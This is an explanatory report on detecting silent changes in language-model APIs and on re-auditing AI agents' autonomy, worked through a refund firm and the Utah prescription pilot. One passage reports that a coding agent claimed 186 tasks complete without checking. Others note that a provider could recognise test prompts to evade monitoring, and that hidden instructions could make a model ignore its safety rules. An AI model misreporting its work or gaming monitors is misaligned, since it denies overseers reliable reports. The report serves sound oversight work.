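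*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites repeat tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same model version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At the lower rate, a firm that repeated 100 saved requests would have a 94% chance of getting at least one different answer, even if the model had not changed.

### A small worked comparison

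Suppose the firm picks three borderline requests, because the agent's answers to easy ones rarely vary. It sends each request ten times in October and ten times in December, and counts how often the agent decides to pay.

| Request | Paid in October | Paid in December | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two parcels, only one of them late | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 |
| Left with a neighbour on the last allowed day | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 |
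| Tracking shows two delivery dates | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 |

The differences add up to 12. A permutation test shows how unusual that is:

1. For each request, mix the 20 answers and deal them at random into two groups of ten.
2. Add up the three differences between the groups.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a total of 12 or more.

If the model hasn't changed, it doesn't matter which answers came from October, so the real total should look like a typical shuffled one. Only 1.4% of shuffles give a total of 12 or more, below the usual 5% threshold, so the firm would conclude that something had changed. The first request alone would not have been enough, because 7% of its shuffles give a difference of 5 or more.

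### False alarms from daily testing

A 5% threshold is reasonable for a single test, but if the firm tested an unchanged model every day, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. Even a result as unusual as the one above would turn up about five times a year.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 365 daily tests, the threshold falls from 5% to about 0.014%, and the chance of any false alarm during the year is at most 5%. But the test becomes less sensitive. With the same overall mix of answers, the total difference would have to reach 18 instead of 12 to trigger an alarm. The firm can regain some sensitivity by collecting more answers each day.

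The same problem arises when a firm checks many features at once. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) look for model changes by comparing features of generated text, such as emotional tone and word variety, and they also use the Bonferroni correction.

Another option is a continuously valid test, which controls false alarms no matter how often someone checks the results. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared such a test with a common method that repeatedly checks the latest results against a fixed threshold. Both had to detect changes in an AI judge that scores other systems. When the judge had not changed, the common method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, compared with 3% for the continuously valid test. That test also caught 83% to 100% of real changes, depending on the kind of change.

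The baseline can cause false alarms too. If the ten October answers happened to be unusual, every later comparison would be skewed, and repeating the test against the same ten answers would seem to confirm the false alarm. The firm should therefore collect many more answers for the baseline than for each daily test.

### Methods for monitoring a model

The published methods differ mainly in how much they learn from each request.

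| Method | What the tester sends | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model Equality Testing | 20–25 prompts, about 10 times each | The text of the answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 ordinary prompts, once each | How typical each answer would be for a trusted copy |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", about 10 times | The probabilities of the next token |
| Border inputs | 5 very short prompts, 3 times each | Which of several nearly tied tokens appears |
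| Fixed-choice questions | 5 questions, 50 times each | How often the model picks each option |

#### Comparing answers

Gao and colleagues compare answers position by position and count the matches. If the model has changed, two old answers should resemble each other more than an old answer resembles a new one:

distance = similarity among old answers + similarity among new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new

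A permutation test then shows whether the distance is larger than chance would produce. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change.

In summer 2024, the researchers used the test on 31 endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with a baseline from Meta's published weights, at less than $1 per audit. The test found that 11 endpoints differed from the baseline, but this doesn't show that they had changed over time. One model served by Perplexity was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

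*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model locally and generates 100 answers to the same prompt. The auditor then scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the trusted copy, and ranks the provider's answer among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly from lowest to highest.

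This test reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It often missed models stored at 8-bit precision, which are only slightly less exact than the originals. The refund firm could use the test only with a downloadable model, because the test requires the trusted copy.

#### Watching probabilities

Along with each token, some providers return the probabilities of the possible tokens, usually as logarithms. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token. They average each possible token's log-probability in the old sample and in the new one, then take the mean difference between these averages across tokens. Because the values fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, they too use a permutation test.

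The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the researchers adjusted the model's weights once, using one example. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. Hourly monitoring with the method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method and $332 for a set of algebra questions.

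The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints for over four months. At one test an hour, a 5% threshold would have produced roughly 19,000 false alarms, so they flagged a change only when the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This left 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. The statistical evidence for these changes is strong, but their causes are unconfirmed. The researchers had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

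The study found no change in OpenAI's own endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. Another study reported a suspected silent update to that snapshot in 2026. A GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure did change once, which is another reason to test through the host the agent uses.

#### Watching near-ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between two or more first tokens. They call these prompts border inputs and their method B3IT. At temperature zero, a model begins its response to most prompts with the same token every time, but on a border input, tiny variations in the calculation decide which token comes first. A small change to the weights can break the near-tie, so that the model gives only one of those tokens.

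To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They then collect 50 baseline answers for each of five border inputs, and three new answers whenever they test.

Three answers to one prompt are weak evidence, because if two tokens are exactly tied, all three answers will be the same 25% of the time by chance. If the refund firm raised an alarm only when this happened on all five prompts, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.25^5, or about 0.1% a day, which is about one every three years. If the model favoured one token 70% to 30% on each prompt, a false alarm would occur about every five months, so the firm should use its baseline answers to set the rule.

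In tests on altered models, B3IT achieved a detection score of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using it for hourly monitoring would cost $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only the text of the answers scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year, about 30 times as much.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected a Mistral model's name to an entirely different model. All 131 endpoints cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the 78% figure may not hold for the most expensive models.

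Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested more recent and expensive models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They asked a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compared how often it picked each option with how often that option appeared in 1,000 saved answers per question. A test of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. It clearly separated all 240 pairs in which one model secretly replaced another. Each pair consisted of two different models, so the result doesn't show how well the method detects a small update to one model.

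### Whether the change matters

These tests can show that a model's outputs have changed, but the refund firm also needs to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance and differences in coding accuracy (R² = 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect link). Some endpoints gave very different answers but were about equally accurate.

A sensitive test can flag a trivial change in a model's output. Zhu and colleagues found that one host left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so the test by Gao and colleagues flagged the endpoint every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek's model to answer in lowercase, their own test reported a difference at least 99% of the time, even though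 the model was the same.

To find out whether a change matters, the firm can rerun saved refund requests with known correct answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests measuring how often two versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or escalating. For the refund firm, the outcomes might be paying, refusing or passing the request to a person. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, but the requests where the versions differ need inspection. This measure would miss a change from paying $20 to paying $12, because both outcomes are payments, so the firm has to compare the amounts as well.

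The saved requests may also leave out the cases that changed. If none of them mentions kitchen knives, they won't reveal that a new safety filter blocks customers who mention them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations with ChatGPT-5 reversed within two months, under the same model name. A test of short refund requests could easily miss a change like that.

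#### Showing that little has changed

If the firm finds no significant rise in errors, the test may have been too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against treating such a result as proof that two models are equivalent. It recommends choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance and testing whether the real difference is smaller.

Suppose the firm will accept a rise of up to one percentage point in the error rate. Suppose also that on 2% of the saved requests, one version is right and the other wrong, with each version right on half of those. The firm would need about 540 requests to rule out a larger rise with 95% confidence. With 100, it could rule out only a rise of more than about 2.3 points.

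### Combining the two kinds of test

The firm can run a lightweight change detector every day and the 540 refund requests whenever the detector raises an alarm. It should also run the requests on a schedule, perhaps monthly, in case the detector misses a change. The refund test should run the whole agent on saved order records, so that a change at a delivery company doesn't affect the result.

| Change detector | Refund test | Likely explanation |
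| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | More errors | The model has changed in a way that affects refunds |
| Alarm | Error rate within the limit | The change is harmless, or affects cases outside the test |
| No alarm | More errors | The detector missed a change, or the fault is in the agent's other software |
| No alarm | Error rate within the limit | No sign of a model change, though customers' requests may still have changed |

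The second row is the hardest to interpret. The firm could add recent requests to the test, especially unusual ones, before deciding whether to re-audit the agent. *RADE* also recommends using both a fixed set of requests, so that the versions can be compared, and a fresh set to cover cases that nobody thought of earlier.

Chishti and colleagues propose automatic checks that block a model update until it meets set standards. These checks work well when the firm controls the switch to the new model. In a silent update, the agent starts using the changed model before the firm can test it, so the firm needs the daily detector to limit how long the agent runs on an untested model.

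The detector should use the same host, region and model settings as the agent, but its prompts should stay fixed. Otherwise the firm's own edits to the agent's instructions could set off an alarm.

### Limits on what a customer can detect

Log-probability tracking is the most sensitive of the cheap methods, but in 2025 only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many model providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also make such tests more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. B3IT needs only text, but it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token.

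A change is harder to detect when the provider routes only some requests differently. Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests to a faulty server at the start of its 2025 routing fault. At that rate, a test of 250 requests would include about two affected answers, too few for any method to distinguish reliably from chance. Larger shares are easier to measure. In simulations of an even split between two models, Miao and colleagues estimated the share with a typical error of about six percentage points from 250 requests and three points from 1,000.

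A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the original model. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using prompts that look like ordinary customer questions. A test prompt that is a single letter, sent every hour, is much easier to recognise, though a provider that changed its system by accident would have no reason to hide the change.

None of these methods can identify the cause with certainty, so the firm may still have to ask the provider what happened. The firm should also read its contract before testing, because some software terms restrict benchmarking or publishing results. Terms that forbid publishing a comparison may still allow a few private requests a day.

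## Re-auditing: what triggers it, what it repeats and what follows

When a change detector raises an alarm or the correction rate climbs, something may have changed, and the refund firm has to decide whether late deliveries should stay at Level 3. In a re-audit, someone examines again whether a segment merits its autonomy level, and can lower the level.

Monitoring compares a few numbers with their usual values. It relies on more assumptions than a re-audit does, including that the autonomy level was right to begin with and that the numbers measure what they should. Suppose the agent got 1% of refunds wrong in spring and reviewers caught 90% of the errors. By autumn it gets 3% wrong and they catch 30%. Reviewers correct 0.9% of refunds both times, so monitoring shows no change. A re-audit would find the problem because it tests the reviewers as well as the agent.

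### The steps of a re-audit

A re-audit of the late-delivery queue could have seven steps:

1. Confirm that the agent, its permissions and its monitors match the promotion record.
2. Rerun a fixed set of saved requests.
3. Try fresh requests of kinds that the saved set leaves out.
4. Have staff judge a recent sample without seeing earlier answers.
5. Examine groups of requests whose errors a good average could hide.
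6. Rehearse the fallback.
7. Decide on the level.

Confirming the configuration depends on records kept at the time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends logging the model's identifier with every decision. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, audited language models for bias in 2025 and again a year later, but had not stored the name of the model that answered in the first round. By 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far, so the only evidence of which OpenAI model had answered was the code that sent the requests.

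The firm also needs to keep complete records of the agent's work. In the 45 coding sessions that *Soei* examined, a tool with a 2 MiB limit on replayed history would have missed 48.1% of the data. The agent's own reports can't replace these records. Of 322 tasks that the coding agent marked complete after editing files, 186 had no check between the edit and the claim of completion.

Zhou recommends checking whether each answer to the saved requests still meets set requirements, since harmless differences in wording are common. The refund firm would check the amount and the recipient. It also has to update the answer key whenever the refund policy changes.

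Fresh requests matter because saved requests and logs contain only what has already happened. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that operational logs can look comprehensive while omitting situations an auditor needs to see, and proposes extra tests chosen to fill those gaps. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, requires evidence for promotion to come from rare operating conditions instead of accumulated running hours. The refund firm could write requests about a postal strike or a parcel with two delivery dates and send them to a test copy of its systems.

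For the blind sample, staff work out 200 recent refunds from scratch, which takes 8 minutes per refund, or 27 hours in all. They should use a source that the agent doesn't, such as the driver's delivery photo, so that a wrong order record doesn't mislead them too. Comparing their answers with the original reviewers' decisions also shows how many errors those reviewers missed.

A random sample contains few cases from small groups, such as orders with several parcels, so the firm should draw extra cases from these groups. *RADE* argues that limits on failure should hold within each affected group as well as on average. Low-value requests should get the same protection from severe failures as high-value ones, although the firm has less money at stake in them.

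The fallback rehearsal tests the staff. *A-CPES* proposes periodically withdrawing the agent and measuring whether the people on duty can take over within the time the work normally allows. It gives a good reason for this test, which is that the agent's own performance figures don't show the staff's loss of skill.

#### Comparing two versions

When the model or prompt has changed since the promotion, the firm can use *RADE*'s measure of how often two versions choose a different type of outcome:

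D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome that a version chooses. Suppose the two versions choose differently on 27 of 540 saved requests. D is then 5%. Staff examine the 27 and find the new version right in 15, the old one right in 8, and either outcome acceptable in 4. The new version makes seven fewer errors overall, despite eight negative flips.

The firm still has to compare the amounts paid before treating a value above zero as a failure. The estimate also depends on how well the saved requests represent live ones. *RADE* is a conceptual paper and reports no trial of the measure.

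A model's answers vary between runs, so the firm should run the old version twice. If the two runs differ on 3% of requests, a D of 5% is much less striking. *RADE* compares consecutive versions, so it can miss gradual change. Three updates that each alter 2% of outcomes could together alter up to 6%. The re-audit should therefore compare the current version with the one that earned the promotion. If that version has been retired, the firm can use the answers saved from it.

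#### The decision

Zhou advises organisations to settle in advance which test results lead to which actions, because good tests may otherwise change nothing. For late deliveries, the firm could set rules like these:

| Result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| All results within the limits | Keep Level 3 and record the date and configuration |
| Ordinary errors slightly above the limit | Keep Level 3, but review a larger sample |
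| Errors concentrated in one group | Return that group to Level 1 |
| Serious errors, or ordinary errors far above the limit | Return the whole queue to Level 1 |
| Reviewers miss planted errors, or the fallback fails | Repair the check before relying on any earlier result |
| Audit not finished by its deadline | Return the queue to Level 1 until it is |

The last rule prevents a busy manager from extending the permission by postponing the audit. The milder response is to review more. In an example Bara invented, a software team finds a faulty test that its sampling had missed, and raises the sampling rate from 15% to 25% without lowering the agent's autonomy.

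*RADE* separates harms that the firm can reasonably price, such as a wrong $20 refund, from those it can't, such as exposing someone's personal data. Savings may offset the first kind, but the second needs a fixed limit that applies however much the firm saves. *RADE* also argues that the operator shouldn't set these limits alone, because looser limits make more deployments look acceptable. At the refund firm, someone who isn't responsible for the queue's costs should make the final decision.

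After a failed audit, the firm also needs to work out how long the fault has lasted. If the last clean audit was 13 weeks ago, the agent has handled 52,000 late-delivery requests since then. Checking all of them would take about 1,733 hours, so the firm needs to find the cause and check only the requests it affected. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests auditing more often for several cycles after the repair to confirm that the fix lasts.

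### The case for a calendar

The argument for re-auditing on fixed dates has three premises:

1. Some harmful changes set off no alarm.
2. Monitors get worse over time.
3. People don't look closely unless a date forces them to.

There is good evidence that a model can change without setting off an alarm. In September 2025, Facchini had models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. All four models gave more money to founders from elite universities. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. The prompts were identical to the byte, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths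 of its original size.

Facchini can't identify what changed behind the name, and developed the theory after collecting the data from both years. The preference for elite graduates also persisted in every model tested, including the successors. An old audit can therefore still show the correct direction of a problem but the wrong size. The size matters to the refund firm because it may accept a kind of error at 1% but not at 5%.

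Monitors can also deteriorate, or be faulty from the start. Reviewers lose concentration, and saved requests stop resembling new ones. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated agents at a bank and found that a common way of setting an alarm threshold flagged about 90% of healthy high-risk agents. Staff who received that many false alarms would soon start to ignore them. The method ignored the difference in size between the original sample and the monitoring sample, and the false alarms disappeared when the researchers corrected this.

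Automated auditors need checking too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who used AI agents to look for faults in other AI systems wanted to know whether the test scenarios reflected current attacks, whether they were becoming repetitive, and how reliable the fault detector was. The study recommends keeping version records of the auditing agents and their prompts, and evaluating them periodically. Without these checks, a change in the auditor could be mistaken for a change in the audited agent.

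The claim that people need a set date for re-auditing has the least evidence. Bara argues that the more capable AI becomes, the harder it is to justify the work of overseeing it. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* lists treating validation as a one-time gate among common mistakes. Both points are plausible, but neither source measures how often firms neglect to re-audit.

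A fixed audit date doesn't guarantee careful work either, because reviewers who know that the audit is in the first week of each quarter may concentrate that week and relax afterwards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI developers, includes unannounced spot checks at random times as one option. The refund firm could keep its quarterly deadline but draw the blind sample from days that nobody knows in advance.

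### What the alternatives miss

The main objection to auditing on a fixed schedule is that faults can appear at any time. A scheduled audit can be a waste of effort if nothing has changed, and it can't catch a fault that begins after it ends. Monitoring and change-triggered audits respond sooner, but each misses other faults.

| Approach | What it finds | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous monitoring | Movements in figures the firm already tracks | Errors that reviewers share with the agent, and faults in the monitors |
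| Re-audit after a change | Effects of changes the firm makes or hears about | Silent updates, and unnoticed changes in customers' requests or delivery data |
| Re-audit by calendar | Lasting faults that no alarm reported | Everything that happens between audits, until the next one |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests regular reviews, with extra ones when the risk changes materially. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends examining each element as often as it is likely to change. The refund firm could check its configuration daily, rerun the saved requests monthly, and do the blind sample and fallback rehearsal quarterly.

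A change can trigger an audit only if the firm knows which changes count. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every certificate name the model version and safety settings it depends on, and define the changes that would require a new evaluation. It acknowledges that there is no agreement on how much a system's abilities should change before it needs certifying again.

### Three triggers for a new evaluation

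Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers. They designed the triggers for model providers, but a firm that uses a model can adapt them.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Provider's duty | What the refund firm could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a threshold, refusals change markedly on fixed safety tests, or a dangerous new ability appears | Evaluate the system again in full | Re-audit, at Level 1 if the stakes are high |
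| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation | Rerun the saved requests |
| Component | The provider changes a part around the model, such as a filter, system prompt, retrieval system or router | Disclose the change by a deadline | Test the requests that the part could affect |

The component trigger would help the refund firm most, because a customer can't see these parts. Today the firm would have to rely on what providers choose to publish. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined keep public release notes, but only two use them to flag safety-relevant changes to existing models.

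Abraham and Bucknall give numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leave open how to choose them. They also expect providers to adjust their systems to the tests. A provider that knows the prompts could keep its system's answers to them stable while other answers drift. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

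#### Matching the response to the change

A full re-audit after every change would be impractical. Shajari argues that a change calls for new limits only if reassessment would alter what the agent may do, and that the size of the change is a poor guide to whether it would. Switching to a new model might change the wording of every customer message without affecting the refunds the agent pays. A one-character edit could raise the refund limit from $50 to $500.

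*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction for robots and other physical systems. Targeted tests may be enough after a minor change, but a change to the system's core behaviour or physical authority may require re-evaluating the whole system. The paper adds that a better average benchmark score isn't enough to justify deploying an update.

AWS sorts changes to an agent into three tiers. Minor rewording of a prompt needs only automated tests, while connecting a new tool also needs a colleague's review. Top-tier changes, which include changing the model and increasing autonomy, also need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. Elsewhere, AWS says it is a mistake to treat prompt changes as low-risk. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the automated tests can catch a small edit with a large effect.

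*A-CPES* is stricter and requires revalidation whenever an agent's memory or tools change. An agent that adds notes to its memory after every case would have to be revalidated each time. The refund firm could instead collect the notes separately, test them together and add them to the agent's memory once a month.

### Whether a new model should suspend the level

Narayanan and Nagaraj take the strictest position on model upgrades. When a provider releases a new version of the model behind an agent, the bank immediately suspends the agent and discards the monitor's baseline, because the old model produced it. The agent returns only after it passes a full revalidation and the bank has built a new baseline. The bank makes no exceptions for agents in the two higher-risk tiers.

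*Soei* would instead lower an agent's autonomy automatically if the upgrade made its results worse. This avoids interrupting an agent that still works well, but it depends on tests that can detect the decline. Neither paper reports what its rule does in practice. *Soei*'s rule is a proposal, and Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation used synthetic data and didn't include a model upgrade.

The refund firm can suspend the agent's permission without stopping the agent. If the firm returns late deliveries to Level 1, the agent continues to propose refunds, and every review adds evidence about the new model. One day at Level 1 costs an extra $540 and covers about 571 requests. If the error rate had risen from 1% to 5%, those requests would contain about 29 errors instead of 6.

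If the firm kept the queue at Level 3 and noticed the same fault after three days, the extra errors would cost about $1,400. At that cost, a day at Level 1 pays for itself only if about four in ten upgrades are that bad. For late deliveries, the firm could reasonably test the new model on saved requests and then let it pay 5% of refunds. If each error cost $200 instead of $20, one bad upgrade in 26 would justify the day at Level 1. The calculation leaves out rare, serious errors, which a day's requests would probably not reveal.

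A suspension rule works only if the firm learns of the upgrade. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose checking the provider's reported version hourly for high-risk agents. But a silent update leaves that version unchanged, so the firm still needs its daily change detector.

### How long to wait between audits

Suppose a fault begins at a random time and only a re-audit can find it, because reviewers read the same wrong delivery dates as the agent. On average it starts halfway between two audits, so:

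expected extra errors = extra errors a week × weeks between audits ÷ 2

If the fault raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, the agent makes 160 extra wrong refunds a week. With quarterly audits, the fault lasts 6.5 weeks on average and causes 1,040 extra wrong refunds. With weekly audits, it lasts half a week on average and causes 80.

Weekly audits would be expensive, though. If each audit takes 70 staff hours at $30 an hour, it costs $2,100. Those hours include 27 for the blind sample, 13 for 100 extra cases from particular groups, 18 for a day's fallback drill, and 12 for everything else. The table assumes one hidden fault a year and a loss of $20 per error.

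| Weeks between audits | Extra wrong refunds | Loss from the fault | Audits for a year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | $1,600 | $109,200 | $110,800 |
| 4 | 320 | $6,400 | $27,300 | $33,700 |
| 8 | 640 | $12,800 | $13,650 | $26,450 |
| 13 | 1,040 | $20,800 | $8,400 | $29,200 |
| 26 | 2,080 | $41,600 | $4,200 | $45,800 |
| 52 | 4,160 | $83,200 | $2,100 | $85,300 |

The total is lowest when the firm spends as much on audits as it loses to the fault:

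best interval = √(2 × cost of an audit ÷ (loss a week × faults a week))

With one fault a year, this gives an interval of about 8 weeks. Because of the square root, a poor guess about how often faults occur does not change the answer much. If they came once in four years, the best interval would only double, to between 16 and 17 weeks. Quarterly audits are therefore a reasonable choice for this queue. But if each error cost $1,000, the firm should audit nearly every week.

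Frequent audits also take up the time of the people being audited. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, the additional interviews, document requests and follow-up work limit how often a company can audit. But the paper also notes that quarterly or half-yearly audits of high-risk areas shorten the time a failure can go unnoticed.

#### What a sample of 200 can detect

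The table assumes that every audit finds the fault. Suppose the firm raises an alarm when the blind sample of 200 contains six or more errors. At an error rate of 1% it would expect two errors, and at 5% it would expect ten. From the binomial distribution:

| True error rate | Chance of six or more errors |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 94% |

A false alarm would occur about once in 16 years with quarterly audits and nearly once a year with weekly audits. The 6% chance of missing a rise to 5% adds less than a week to the average delay, because the next audit would probably find it.

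Smaller faults can cause more errors in total because audits take longer to find them. If the error rate rises to 2%, each audit has only a 21% chance of raising the alarm, so a quarterly audit takes about 54 weeks on average to find the fault. At 40 extra errors a week, the agent will have made nearly 2,200 by then, compared with about 1,180 from the larger fault.

A blind sample of 1,000 with an alarm at 16 errors would detect the rise to 2% about 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% per audit. The average delay would fall to about 9 weeks and the extra errors to about 350. The larger sample takes 107 more staff hours per audit, which adds $12,800 a year. It would save about $36,500 per hidden fault of this size, so it is worthwhile if such faults occur more than about once every three years.

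The firm could also add up the results of successive audits, as the cumulative sum does for weekly samples. Four quarterly samples of 200 contain 800 refunds, and 16 errors among them would be much stronger evidence than four errors in a single sample.

### What rules and standards require

Few rules specify when a firm that uses an AI agent should re-audit it. Most apply to the company that builds the system, or only to particular industries.

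New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception, because it binds employers that use AI in hiring. They must commission an independent bias audit, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini criticises the assumption that a system stays the same for that long.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring, to have a system assessed again after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, which is called post-market monitoring.

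Organisations that use a high-risk system have lighter duties under the Act. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report risks. An organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Choosing refunds for late parcels isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the refund firm would not have to repeat an assessment under these rules.

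The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Abraham and Bucknall point out that European guidance on substantial modification of general-purpose models includes a threshold based on computing power. The threshold applies mainly to further training, so a new filter or router could change an agent's behaviour without coming near it.

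The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan binds the manufacturer, not the hospital that uses the device. The refund firm could copy the idea by agreeing in advance that, for example, a new model may go live if it passes the 540 saved requests and a week at Level 1.

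US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk also applies to banks that buy their models from others. It lacks the force of law, although examiners can consider how well a bank manages its models. According to Narayanan and Nagaraj, the standard practice is for a bank to keep an inventory of its models with the validation and monitoring status of each. They argue that this works poorly for agents because it treats a model as unchanged until the bank records a change. A provider's update can make the validation out of date without any action by the bank.

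AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires independent testing at least every three months, which is close to the interval that the refund firm's own figures support. It binds only firms that seek certification or promise in a contract to comply. The refund firm might first encounter AIUC-1 as a buyer, when an agent's vendor offers a certificate. It would need to check which configuration the vendor had tested, because a certificate for the vendor's standard agent doesn't cover the firm's own refund policy, payment tool or reviewers.

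## Three deployments on the public record

A few organisations have published accounts of raising an AI agent's autonomy in stages, or of withdrawing it. Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, an engineer at Microsoft has described agents that repair a cloud network, and OpenAI has reported pausing and then partly restoring its own use of a model. The record is fullest for Utah, which has published the contract, its correspondence and some results.

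### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses an AI system to renew prescriptions for people in Utah, a task that state rules reserve for licensed clinicians. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such a rule for a limited time if the agency that enforces it agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Officials and the company signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025, although the published copy is still headed "Draft". The service went live in December or January, depending on the source.

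The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances. A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of the current medicine.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that shares prescription records.
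3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in the patient's health.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines.
5. It recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The second step gives the system a source besides the patient's photo, so an old label alone shouldn't mislead it. Pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to one of the company's physicians.

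The agreement has three phases, which match Levels 1 to 3 closely.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Autonomy level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy | 1, approve first |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | 2, review all afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | 3, review a sample |

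#### Conflicting accounts of the phases

Drawing on Politico's reporting, an early article in Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, said phase one required 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement has no such rule, but the state has since adopted one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, and each medication group now advances separately after 250 of its own.

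The unit has also changed from patients in the agreement to prescriptions in the FAQ. One patient with three chronic conditions can account for three prescriptions, which are weaker evidence than one prescription for each of three unrelated people.

The sources disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. In April 2026 the state also said that in phase two a clinician must review each prescription soon after it goes out. The 10% figure may belong to phase three, where it is the top of the range. The parties could also have agreed to change the phase two requirement, but the FAQ's list of contract changes doesn't include this.

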